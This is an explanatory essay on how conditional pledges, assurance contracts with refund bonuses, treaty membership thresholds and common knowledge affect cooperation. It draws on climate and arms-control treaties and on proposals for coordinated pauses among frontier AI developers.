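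Half of the 44 students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Another 13, or about 30 percent, gave nothing, whatever the others gave. Six increased their contributions until the others' average reached about 10 tokens, then reduced them. Even the conditional cooperators mostly gave a little less than the others' average, and only four of the 22 matched it exactly. Fischbacher and colleagues suggest that this shortfall is why cooperation usually declines in repeated games. At these rates, about three in four randomly chosen groups of four would contain at least one complete free rider, so a pledge that depends on everyone will often fail.

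National publics appear less interested in matching others. In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, Tingley and Tomz (2013) analyzed a 2009 survey in the United States and 12 European countries. On average, 79 percent of respondents wanted to do as much as possible about climate change even if others did less, while 21 percent wanted to do only as much as others. In a World Bank poll covering 16 countries, 86 percent wanted their country to act whether or not other countries reached an agreement, and only 8 percent wanted action solely if the others agreed. Answering a survey doesn't commit anyone to act, but people who expected action to raise energy prices were at least as supportive as those who did not.

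Tingley and Tomz also asked 708 Americans, recruited online, how the US should respond to changes in other countries' use of fossil fuels. Respondents wanted larger American cuts if others cut, but on average did not want smaller ones if others burned more. When a government makes a conditional pledge, its public may therefore support the offer to do more if others do, but not the threat to do less if they don't, so other governments have reason to doubt the threat.

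Conditional pledges do not seem to win over foreign publics either. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, ran experiments with more than 10,000 people in countries with high emissions. Hearing that another country had made a conditional pledge did not increase the cuts people wanted from their own. Hearing about an unconditional pledge increased them slightly, if the pledge was more ambitious than what the respondent already wanted. In most countries, people liked conditions on their own country's pledge only for the last part of an ambitious promise, perhaps because they did not want to bear an unfair burden. Aklin and colleagues conclude that conditional pledges do more to build support at home than to obtain larger commitments abroad.

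### Churchill's naval holiday

In March 1912 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the British navy, proposed that Britain and Germany both take a year off from building battleships. He told Parliament that if Germany did not build the three it planned for 1913, Britain would not build five of its own. He repeated the idea in March 1913 and in a speech in Manchester that October. According to The Spectator (1913), Britain planned to start four large ships the following year and Germany two, and Britain would delay its four for twelve months if Germany did the same with its two.

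This was an unusually precise conditional pledge. It specified the country, the number of ships and the period. A new battleship is also hard to hide. But the four British ships excluded any connected with Canada and any that "new developments in the Mediterranean" might require. Britain would have decided for itself how many of those it needed, so it could have kept building during the holiday.

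The German replies were polite and noncommittal. Churchill later recalled a courteous message from the Kaiser in 1912 saying that such arrangements were possible only between allies. In February 1913 the German navy minister, Alfred von Tirpitz, discussed the naval budget in a parliamentary committee, and a cable published as *Limiting the Fleets* ran under a headline saying Germany was ready to accept Churchill's offer. But the supposed offer was a 60 percent British superiority in ships, not a pause. An editorial, *A Naval Agreement*, then presented the March 1913 proposal as Britain's response to German interest. In April the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, addressed the proposal in parliament. Another cable, *Britain and Germany*, summed up his remarks as "concrete proposals wanted".

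When Churchill supplied the details in October, a leading Conservative newspaper in Germany called the idea unworthy of serious discussion. The paper argued that accepting it would mean admitting that Germany was building its fleet against Britain. A year's pause would also have preserved Britain's lead, so Germany had less reason to want one. The two countries still had not agreed on a holiday when war began in August 1914.

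Churchill could gain from the offer even if Germany refused. He belonged to a Liberal government, and many Liberals wanted to spend less on the navy. He could tell them that he had offered to stop and Germany had not agreed. It is unclear how much this helped. The International Churchill Society (2015) describes opposition from Conservatives, a hostile press and even members of the government. Churchill's cabinet colleagues still fought him so hard over the 1914 naval budget that he nearly resigned.

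Churchill was probably sincere about the plan, though he never had to prove it because Germany refused. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that probably only Churchill took the plan seriously, and the German ambassador in London reported that Churchill was completely serious.

### The ranges at Copenhagen

Around the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, the European Union and Australia each promised a minimum cut in emissions by 2020 and offered a larger one if other countries acted too.

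| Offer for 2020 | Condition |
|---|---|
| EU: 20% below 1990 | None |
| EU: 30% below 1990 | Other developed countries commit to comparable cuts, and developing countries contribute adequately |
| Australia: 5% below 2000 | None |
| Australia: up to 15% below 2000 | Major developing economies substantially restrain emissions, and advanced economies make commitments comparable to Australia's |
| Australia: 25% below 2000 | The world agrees on an ambitious deal to stabilize greenhouse gases at 450 parts per million or lower |

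The EU itself decided whether its condition had been met. In 2010 the European Commission, its executive body, considered raising the target to 30 percent and concluded that other countries had not done enough. The EU kept its 20 percent target. Its emissions in 2020 were about 30 percent below the 1990 level anyway, partly because of the pandemic, so the extra effort it had held back was smaller than it looked.

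Australia had an independent adviser, the Climate Change Authority. In 2014 it concluded that other countries had done enough for Australia to go beyond 5 percent, and it recommended 15 percent plus credit carried over from earlier years. The government, which had never promised to accept anyone else's judgment, stayed at 5 percent.

These offers also show the circularity problem, since the EU and Australia were each waiting for comparable commitments from other rich countries, including each other. All of them could stay at the bottom of their ranges without breaking a promise. Nobody was responsible for collecting the offers and working out the highest level at which all the conditions would hold. There was also no agreed way to compare the commitments, which used different base years.

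### Conditional contributions under the Paris Agreement

Aklin and colleagues count more than 120 countries whose plans under the Paris Agreement, called nationally determined contributions (NDCs), explicitly depend on financial transfers or on other countries' ambition. The UN climate secretariat's *2023 NDC Synthesis Report* found that carrying out the conditional parts depends mostly on access to finance, technology and technical support. These countries are therefore mostly offering to cut more if others help them, rather than to match others' cuts.

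This kind of offer can backfire. Aklin and colleagues found that people were less willing to send money to a poorer country if it added a conditional pledge to a weak unconditional one than if it made only the unconditional pledge. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (2023) argues that very few contributions use conditions, and that most of those are too vague or too hard to compare to have much effect. It proposes a formal mechanism for combining binding commitments that depend on one another.

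According to UN figures reported by the Mail & Guardian, carrying out only the unconditional parts of countries' climate pledges would leave emissions in 2030 about 12 billion tonnes above a path consistent with 2°C of warming. Carrying out the conditional parts as well would close only about 2 billion tonnes of that gap.

The newest plans have done little to change this. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that fully carrying out current pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 percent between 2025 and 2035. The UN Environment Programme's most ambitious path for returning to 1.5°C by 2100 requires a 45 percent cut. Even if countries also fulfilled every conditional promise, emissions in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes above that path, according to the UN text reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). By November 18, 2026, 167 parties had submitted new contributions.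 UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from that month's climate conference, puts expected warming at around 2.6°C if countries fully carry out their plans.

### One price for everyone

Shortly before the Paris conference, MacKay, Cramton and colleagues (2015) argued in *How to design climate negotiations* that individual commitments followed by reviews would not stop countries from free riding. They wanted countries to make a common commitment instead, each saying "I will if you will" about a global carbon price. Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft explain in *An International Carbon-Price Commitment Promotes Cooperation* that a uniform price is a natural focal point, a solution that people tend to converge on without bargaining over every detail. Each country could impose the price through a tax, tradable permits or a mixture, and would keep the revenue.

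Matching could lead countries to cut more emissions. Suppose five identical countries each gain €1 from every tonne that any of them cuts. A self-interested country acting alone will cut only the tonnes that cost it less than €1, so it sets its carbon price at €1. If the others will match whatever price it sets, each further tonne it cuts brings four more from them. Those five tonnes are worth €5 to it, so it now prefers a price of €5. Each country also has to consider only one number, whereas the Copenhagen offers combined different base years, percentages and conditions.

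Real countries differ, which is a serious difficulty for the proposal. A price that is modest for a rich country may be too high for a poor one. If everyone has to agree on the price, the least willing country sets it unless others pay that country to accept a higher one. Governments could also undermine the price while formally charging it, for example by cutting other fuel taxes or subsidizing heavy emitters. Checking compliance would therefore mean examining much of a country's tax system.

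Aklin and colleagues add their results to research suggesting that bargaining between countries is not the main obstacle to climate policy, and that the balance of power among domestic interests may matter more. If so, a promise that foreigners will pay the same carbon price may not persuade the people blocking one at home.

A common price also leaves countries tempted to defect. In the five-country example, a country that goes back to €1 while the others stay at €5 saves more than it loses. The others could respond by lowering their own prices, but they would hurt themselves and each other. Tingley and Tomz found little public support for that sort of retaliation. There was much more support for imposing economic sanctions on polluters and shaming them in international forums, especially when the polluter was violating a treaty.

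## Assurance contracts and treaty thresholds

A country that has promised to match other countries' carbon price can still save money by breaking its promise. An assurance contract binds its signers only if a set number of parties sign. It removes the temptation to break the promise only if a court or another authority punishes anyone who violates the contract.

Suppose the five firms are in the prisoner's dilemma, with *t* = 1. A contract takes effect only if all five sign, and any firm that then races faces a court fine much larger than its possible gain. If one firm refuses to sign, the contract never takes effect, everyone keeps racing, and all five get 0. The firms that signed are no worse off than if they had refused. If four have signed, the fifth gets 10 by signing and 0 by refusing. Signing therefore never leaves a firm worse off, and no firm risks slowing alone and getting −4.

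*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) uses the example of a town facing a flood to show two obstacles to cooperation, the fear of acting alone and the temptation to let others do the work. A dike six feet high will hold the river back, and anything lower is useless. A person who works on the dike while everyone else stays home loses 100. If the others build it, a person gets 900 by helping and 950 by staying home. The mayor can remove the fear of acting alone by announcing that work will begin only if enough people turn up to finish the dike. To remove the temptation to stay home as well, the mayor has to announce that work will begin only if everyone in town agrees to help.

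Even then, the town may flood if signing up takes any trouble, such as a walk to the town hall. People who expect a neighbor to refuse will not bother, and their neighbors will reason the same way about them. For a company, the trouble might be legal fees or having to tell investors that it is willing to stop.

### What refunds can do

Economists had already studied a similar contract, in which people offer money for something they would all use and get it back if the total falls short. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, asked whether this simple rule could overcome free riding without a government to impose it.

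Suppose a streetlight costs $100 and is worth $60 to each of two neighbors. If they offer $50 each, or $60 and $40, neither wants to offer less, because the light would not go up. Offering nothing is also an equilibrium, since neither neighbor would pay $100 alone for something worth $60. Bagnoli and Lipman rule this out by assuming that nobody offers more than the light is worth to them. Each neighbor can then count on the other to offer no more than $60, so an offer below $40 can never get the light built, while an offer of $40 or more might, and costs nothing if it fails. Bagnoli and Lipman proved that, with such futile offers excluded, people raise exactly the cost of the light whenever it is worth more than that in total, and nobody pays more than it is worth to them.

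This result requires everyone to know what the light is worth to everyone else, which Bagnoli and Lipman call a very strong assumption. The result also depends on the choice being all or nothing. Suppose the street could have two lights. The first is worth $100 to each of the two neighbors and the second $70, and the lights cost $100 for one or $230 for both. Both lights are worth building, but at least one neighbor would have to pay $115 or more. That neighbor could offer $100 less and lose only the second light, worth $70.

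If firms can choose how much to slow down, each can contribute a little less without making the whole agreement fail. Bagnoli and Lipman address the same problem in funding public goods by raising the money in rounds, one unit of the good at a time, and stopping at the first round that falls short. Firms could likewise agree on a small slowdown first and sign a separate contract for each further step.

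### Paying signers when the contract fails

To overcome pessimism about whether others will sign, Tabarrok proposed the dominant assurance contract, in which an organizer promises each signer a bonus if the contract misses its threshold. Suppose an organizer offers each of the five firms a bonus of 1 if fewer than five sign. A firm that signs now gets 1 if any rival refuses and 10 if all the others sign, while a firm that refuses gets 0 either way. Signing is better whatever the firm believes its rivals will do, so all five sign and the organizer pays nothing.

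The contract works less well when people do not know how much others value the good. Tabarrok analyzes a large group in which each person's value is equally likely to be anything from zero to a known maximum. A profit-maximizing organizer will require about half the group to sign, and the contract will succeed only about half the time. The essay *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that such contracts cannot raise much money in most realistic conditions, because it is hard to identify many people who value the good above some minimum. That is less of a problem with five firms or a dozen governments, which an organizer can study individually.

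Cason and Zubrickas (2017), in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, ran the first experiment on the idea, with bonuses proportional to what each person had offered. Participants responded to the bonuses roughly as the theory predicts but made systematic errors. According to Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), the bonuses increased the provision of public goods.

*Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) reports success rates from a later experiment, in which Purdue University students were put into groups of ten. Each project needed 300 experimental dollars and was worth between 20 and 100 to each student, who knew only their own figure. Every project was worth more to the group than it cost. Students had two minutes to make pledges, could not withdraw them, and could see the running total.

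| Bonus if the project fails | Projects funded | Average shortfall of failed projects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 86 |
| 20% of all pledges | 60.5% | 29 |
| 20% of pledges made in the first minute | 67.0% | 50 |

The difference between the two kinds of bonus could be due to chance, but both clearly did better than no bonus. In failed projects, about 22 percent of students pledged nothing when there was no bonus, compared with 8 percent when there was one. Without bonuses, students who saw the others hold back early were less likely to pledge later, and rivals who have watched each other race for years are in a similar position.

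Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) reports an experiment by the same three economists that more closely resembles a slowdown, because people who stayed out could earn more than those who joined. Owners decided whether to sell assets that a buyer wanted to combine, and the sales went through only if enough owners agreed. By the second half of the sessions, a refund bonus had raised the number of sales by 35 percent, and groups reached the threshold nearly twice as often.

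Offering a bonus may encourage people to join. In the experiment in *Threshold Implementation with Refund Bonuses in Decentralized Financial Markets*, entrepreneurs with good projects offered bonuses more often than those with bad ones, and investors invested more often when offered one. But the organizer of a slowdown would need enough money to offer each firm more than it would lose by signing, and if one firm refused for its own reasons, the organizer would have to pay the other four.

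### Free riding or a veto

Requiring everyone to sign prevents free riding but lets any one party block the agreement. A lower threshold makes blocking harder and free riding easier. The five firms get this with *t* = 1 if exactly the required number sign.

| Signatures required | Each signer gets | Each outsider gets | Firms needed to block the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | no outsiders | 1 |
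| 4 | 6.5 | 12 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 |

If four signatures are enough and four firms have signed, the fifth would get only 10 by signing, so it stays out and gets 12. None of the four wants to withdraw, because the contract would then fail and the firm would get 0 instead of 6.5. Tabarrok proved the same about his own contract. If the threshold is below the size of the group, exactly the required number sign and the rest free-ride, even with a bonus for signers.

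Each of the five firms would prefer to stay out while the others sign. If they cannot agree on which firm stays out, each may leave its decision partly to chance. With a threshold of four, the firms are in equilibrium when each signs with a probability of about 93 percent, and the contract then fails about 4 percent of the time. With a threshold of three, that probability is only about 58 percent, and the contract fails about a third of the time. The contract fails more often with the lower threshold because each firm has more hope that the others will reach it without its signature.

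These figures suggest requiring nearly every firm to sign, but they rest on the assumption that every firm wants the slowdown. Suppose each firm has a 10 percent chance of refusing for its own reasons, such as a new chief executive or pressure from its government, and otherwise signs. A contract that needs all five signatures then succeeds 59 percent of the time, and one that needs four succeeds 92 percent of the time. The higher chance of success may justify the 12 that goes to an outsider.

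A firm with a veto can also profit from it. Suppose four firms have signed a contract that needs five, and together they will gain 40 if the last firm signs. That firm can demand a large share of the 40 for its signature, even if it wants the slowdown as much as they do. If several firms realize this, each will try to sign last.

Fairness also affects whether coalitions form. McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, let players vote on a minimum membership before deciding whether to join. In theory, players who care only about money choose the most efficient minimum, and the group forms. In the experiments, the vote worked very well when efficiency required everyone to join. When it required only some players to join, they often blocked groups that would have earned them money, apparently because they disliked seeing outsiders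 do better. A firm offered 6.5 while a rival collects 12 might well block an agreement for the same reason.

### When nobody can enforce the agreement

No court can fine a government for leaving a treaty. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that its members want to stay in. Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) models such treaties in two ways, and in both they can achieve little when many countries share a resource.

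In the five-firm example, suppose there is no court and no minimum number of members. A firm can leave at any time, and the remaining members then do whatever is best for them as a group. If one of the five leaves, the other four still gain by slowing, so they carry on, and the firm that left gets 12 instead of 10. If a second firm leaves, the remaining three carry on, and the second firm gets 9 instead of 6.5. But if a third leaves, the last two would get −0.5 each by slowing, so they stop and everyone gets 0. The last three members therefore stay. This stable agreement is the smallest one that benefits its members, and it earns the five firms 27 in total, compared with 50 if all of them slowed.

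Writing "all five must sign" into the agreement does not help if the members can change that rule later. If the fifth firm refuses, the other four get 0 each by keeping the rule and 6.5 each by dropping it. The fifth firm can see this, so the rule gives it no reason to sign.

The losses can be much larger when there are more parties. Suppose 200 countries can each make a cut that costs $2.50 and is worth $1 to every country. Cutting is worthwhile for those who do it once three countries take part, so the stable treaty has three members, and each gains 50 cents. If all 200 made the cut, each would gain $197.50. Now suppose the cut costs $199.50. Cutting is worthwhile only if all 200 take part, so full membership is stable because any country that left would end the treaty. But each country gains only 50 cents. Barrett (1999) proved a similar result for repeated games, in which a self-enforcing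 treaty can sustain cooperation among about 200 countries only when the gains are small.

The outlook for races is somewhat less bleak than this. Each rival that races lowers a slowing firm's payoff by 1.5, so a small group cannot gain by slowing while many others race. With 20 firms instead of five, the smallest stable group would have nine members. Later economists have also found conditions that let large groups stay stable even when the gains are large, for instance when countries differ in certain ways or can pay each other to join.

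Most environmental treaties include a minimum membership rule, although each government would like to free-ride. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice explain this in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* with a model in which governments first agree on a minimum and then decide whether to join. They choose a binding minimum, and some of them form a coalition that the minimum keeps stable. The rule helps only if governments believe that nobody will waive it later.

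### The Montreal and Kyoto protocols

In 1987, governments negotiating in Montreal agreed to cut the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol would take effect on January 1, 1989, if at least eleven parties, together accounting for at least two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it by then. Countries that used hardly any of the chemicals could easily have supplied eleven ratifications, but the consumption threshold meant that the protocol could not start without most of the big users. No single country accounted for a third of consumption, so none could block it alone.

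The protocol took effect on schedule, with far more than eleven parties. The threshold may not be why they joined, because the treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and DuPont, the largest producer, had come to support international limits. The threshold and the trade restrictions probably worked together. The threshold assured each large user that it would not be cutting alone, and the restrictions reduced the benefit of staying out once the others had joined. The parties then tightened the limits in stages, much as Bagnoli and Lipman's neighbors add one streetlight at a time. The original treaty only required them to cut the main chemicals by half, but within three years of signing it they agreed to phase those chemicals out completely.

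The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on greenhouse gas emissions for industrialized countries. It could take effect only after 55 countries ratified it, including industrialized countries that had produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced about 36 percent. After President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, the remaining countries could reach 55 percent only if Russia joined, because Russia had produced about 17 percent and the others together had produced less than 47 percent.

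Russia used this position to win concessions. The other parties had already agreed to give it more credit for the carbon that its forests absorb. In May 2004 the European Union accepted terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said on the same day that Russia would speed up its ratification. Russia ratified that November, and the protocol took effect in February 2005. Russia's own target required no cuts, because its industry had collapsed after 1990 and its emissions were well below the limit. The other parties had conceded a good deal for a ratification that did little directly for the climate, although the protocol could not have taken effect without it.

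The threshold also did nothing to keep countries to their limits once the protocol was in force. Canada missed its target by a wide margin and withdrew without penalty. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that a new climate treaty would have to enforce both participation and compliance. He suggested that trade restrictions might do this, but doubted that governments would believe the threat or accept it as legitimate.

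### The test ban that never took effect

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in 1996. It will take effect only when it has been ratified by 44 listed countries, which took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Britain, Russia and China wanted a rule that would include India, Pakistan and Israel, so that no country that had nuclear weapons or was close to having them could stay outside. India objected strongly to being on the list and refused to sign.

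The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty works like the five-firm contract with a unanimity rule, except that 44 named countries must all ratify it. Even if each country had a 98 percent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all 44 would do so is only about 41 percent. The real chances were much lower, and the treaty is still not in force. The US Senate voted against it in 1999. China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, which raised the number of missing ratifications to nine.

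Yet the big nuclear powers almost entirely stopped testing. The Soviet Union's last test was in 1990, Britain's in 1991 and the United States' in 1992. France and China stopped in 1996. India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and then announced they would not test again. North Korea, which tested six times between 2006 and 2017, is the only country known to have exploded a nuclear device this century. The United States has accused Russia and China of conducting very small tests, which are hard to detect.

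The treaty does not fully explain the halt in testing, because three of the five main nuclear powers had stopped before it existed. They had already carried out hundreds of tests between them and could learn much of what they still needed from computer models and experiments without a nuclear explosion. A country that resumes testing also gives its rivals, some of which have more to learn, an excuse to do the same. In terms of the five-firm example, *t* was probably low, and each country preferred to refrain from testing as long as the others did.

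The treaty did help countries see whether others were refraining from nuclear tests. Its signatories built most of the planned worldwide network of earthquake, sound and radiation sensors without waiting for it to take effect, and the network detected all six North Korean tests. But no country can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force, which makes accusations about very small tests hard to settle.

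Restraint on nuclear testing lasts only as long as each side expects it from the others. When Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, it said it would not test unless the United States did. In October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would begin testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, although his energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

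### Who may sign such a contract

Courts can enforce contracts between companies, but a contract to slow down may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main antitrust law in the United States, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the good and bad effects of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause is in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

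A court that did consider the reasons for a pause might still reject them. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case about an association of engineers that forbade its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to worse work and endanger the public. The court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought anything from the companies. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who can sue even if the federal government does not.

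The risk to companies depends on how the pause is designed. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) contains the most detailed design. Developers of the most advanced AI models would test them for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help make biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models. They would resume only after someone had investigated the problem and the models had met agreed safety thresholds. The pause is triggered by a failed test rather than a number of signatures, but developers could easily add a clause that starts the scheme only when all of them have joined.

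Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, and Felstead assesses the legal risk.

| Version | What holds developers to it | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between developers, with penalties | High |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's separate contract with the same auditor | Lower than for a pausing agreement, but uncertain |
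| Required pausing | A law and a regulator | Very low |

A prosecutor would use the same commitments, notification duties, verification and penalties that make a pause hold to prove that the companies had an agreement and what its terms were. A vague understanding would be harder to prosecute, but also harder for rivals to rely on. American courts also generally refuse to enforce illegal agreements, so a company that broke the pause might escape the contract's penalty.

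Alaga and Schuett prefer the mutual auditor to the pausing agreement and suggest that working through a third party could avoid some of the antitrust problems, though they say they are not experts on the subject. Felstead is more doubtful, since one company's failed test would still reduce another company's output. Companies may also not want to give one auditor so much power over them, and if they use several, a company that is behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

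All the remedies would need government help. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration among competitors. Felstead wants new guidance to explain when courts should weigh the benefits of a pause instead of condemning it outright. Such guidance would not stop private lawsuits. A law requiring developers to stop at specified danger levels would largely solve the problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. However, Felstead sees no sign that Congress will pass one soon. He opposes a general exemption for AI companies, which could use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

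A company can therefore call publicly for a slowdown even when its lawyers would not let it sign an agreement to slow down. This is one fairly good explanation for such calls by companies in the United States, but it does not explain calls by governments, which can sign treaties. Public statements can also carry legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts that had invited its main rival to end a price war during a conference call with stock analysts. Asking the government for a rule is safer than making rivals an offer, because American antitrust law generally does not apply to petitions for legislation.

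### A threshold pledge for researchers

Employees could try a version of the assurance contract without waiting for their companies. A 2026 proposal, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, suggests that researchers pledge to stop working on more capable AI for a number of months if a minimum number of employees at each leading company sign the same pledge. They could take leave, walk out, or do only safety research. The initial list has seven companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. The proposal leaves the number of signatures and months open, and recommends first surveying researchers on what they would accept.

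Until the pledge reached its threshold, a website would keep signers' names secret but publish how many people had signed at each company, without naming the companies. Like a refund for donors, secrecy should ensure that signers lose nothing if the pledge fails. It protects them less than a refund protects donors, because the organizers would have to confirm where each signer works without alerting the employer, and according to the proposal, there may be no completely safe way to do this.

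Requiring signatures from every company gives each company's staff a veto. Chinese researchers might be unable to sign even if they agreed, because their government could punish them. Signing could also be risky for foreign researchers in the United States, who could have only 60 days to find another visa sponsor if they lost their jobs. Leaving out the Chinese companies would make the threshold easier to reach, but some American researchers might then refuse to sign because those companies could catch up while the others paused.

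The pledge is also not binding, as an assurance contract would be. Signers could withdraw beforehand if their circumstances changed, and nobody could make them walk out once the pledge reached its threshold. They would have to trust that hundreds of strangers at rival companies would risk their jobs on the same day. The pledge is still a proposal, and its author is looking for someone else to organize it.

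## What saying it in public adds: common knowledge

The website in the researchers' proposal would publish the number of signatures. The organizers could email the same number to each signer, but someone who reads a public page also knows that the others can read it. That may matter to a person deciding whether to walk out.

Suppose a consultant finds that the five firms' technology is dangerous. If the consultant tells each firm in confidence, the firms have private knowledge. Each knows about the danger but not whether its rivals do. If the consultant also tells each firm that the other four know, they have shared knowledge, but a firm may still wonder whether its rivals know that it knows. If the consultant announces the finding at a meeting all five attend, it becomes common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

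David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of the idea in *Convention* (1969), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*. He wanted to explain arrangements such as driving on the right, which each driver follows because the others do and expect it. In 1976 Robert Aumann gave a mathematical definition. It starts with every situation that one person considers possible, adds every situation that anyone would consider possible in any of those, and keeps repeating that step. A fact is common knowledge if it is true in every situation reached this way, so a single chain of doubts leading to a situation where the fact is false is enough to prevent it.

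In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe used common knowledge to explain public ceremonies and mass advertising. Morris and Shin (2000) describe his statistical test of the idea in *Global Games*. Advertisers pay more per viewer during the Super Bowl, when viewers know that a huge audience is watching. Those that pay this premium tend to sell things people want more when others have them too, such as Macintosh computers and beer, rather than batteries.

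### Why a hundred confirmations may not be enough

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that even a long series of private assurances can fail to produce the coordination that common knowledge makes possible. Suppose two firms think a technology is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. If it is dangerous and both slow down, each gains 10. A firm that slows alone, or slows when the technology is safe, loses 20. A firm that races gains 0. So even a firm that knows the technology is dangerous will slow only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to slow too.

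Only the first firm finds out whether the technology is dangerous. If it is, the firm's computer emails the second firm, whose computer automatically confirms. The first computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message goes missing. Each message has a 1 percent chance of going missing, so the computers send 100 messages on average.

If the second firm receives no message, the technology is almost certainly safe, so the firm races. Suppose the first firm knows about the danger but gets no confirmation. Either its message or the reply was lost. The message is slightly more likely to have been lost, because the second firm could reply only if the message arrived. The chance that the second firm heard nothing and will race is therefore just over one half, so the first firm races too.

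The second firm has the same problem if it receives one message but no answer to its confirmation. It is slightly more likely than not that the confirmation was lost, in which case the first firm will race. The same argument applies however many messages get through, so both firms race even though both know about the danger and know that the other knows.

If the first firm announces the danger at a meeting both attend, neither has to worry about an unconfirmed message. Both can then slow in equilibrium, though both racing is also an equilibrium. *Faulty Communication* extends Rubinstein's result to larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all together, so a series of two-country summits could fail to create common knowledge, just as the emails did.

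However, an announcement can work without being certain to reach everyone. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, a mediator informs both players in the same way. If a mediator emails both firms and each message has a 1 percent chance of going missing, a firm that receives its message is 99 percent sure that the other did too. That is well above two thirds, so both can slow without being certain what the other knows. Rubinstein also doubted that real people would follow the original argument. He found it hard to imagine that a player whose screen showed 17 messages would still hold back.

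### A little private doubt

The firms can also fail to coordinate even if every message arrives. Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, studied two-player games with two choices in which each player observes the payoffs with a small error. They found that these errors can leave only one reasonable outcome where there had been two. The players choose the less risky option, even if the other would be better for both.

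Suppose *t* = 0 and each of the five firms gets an extra payoff *x* for slowing, perhaps because customers approve. In the original example, *x* is 0. If *m* rivals slow, slowing yields 1.5*m* − 4 + *x* more than racing. A firm therefore always slows if *x* is above 4 and always races if *x* is below −2. If *x* is between −2 and 4, universal slowing and universal racing are both equilibria, as long as *x* is common knowledge.

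Now suppose each firm has only a private estimate of *x*, with a small error. A firm whose estimate is just above −2 would slow only if it were nearly sure that all four rivals would. But it thinks each rival is about as likely to have a lower estimate as a higher one, and rivals with estimates below −2 will race, so it races too. A firm with a slightly higher estimate can work this out, so it also races, and the same reasoning applies up to an estimate of 1. It stops there because a firm with an estimate above 1 will slow even if it expects only two of its four rivals to do so. Similar reasoning, starting with firms whose estimates are above 4 and who always slow, shows that firms with estimates between 1 and 4 slow too. At *x* = 0, all five firms therefore race, however small the errors are, although each would get 10 if they all slowed.

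Morris and Shin offer a shortcut that gives the same answer. Each player treats every proportion of the others choosing an action as equally likely, then takes the action with the highest expected payoff. A firm therefore expects half of its rivals to slow, which is below the two-thirds threshold for *t* = 0. Each rival that slows adds the same 1.5 to the advantage of slowing, so the threshold applies to the rivals' average chance of slowing, whether they move together or decide separately.

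A call therefore matters when it moves the firms' beliefs past that threshold. If the firms have small private doubts, a reward of slightly more than 1 for slowing could also be enough, although a firm would need more than 4 to slow whatever the others did. With *t* = 1, as before, no belief is enough to make a firm slow.

In Morris and Shin's model, players react to public news more strongly than its accuracy alone would justify, because each also uses it to predict what the others will do. Morris and Shin suggest this is why financial markets seem to overreact when central bankers state the obvious. Honest talk about private estimates can also restore the better outcome in a two-player version of their game, but only if a player who plays safe does not gain when the other takes the risk. The five firms do not meet that condition, so Aumann's objection applies here too.

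### How people react to public news

Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and Pinker tested the effect of common knowledge in a 2014 study. Participants could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to work with a partner for a higher one, which they got only if the partner chose the same. More of them took the risk when a loudspeaker announced the payoffs than when a messenger told both partners or when each found out separately. The Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) notes that researchers had rarely studied this kind of cooperation, in which both people benefit.

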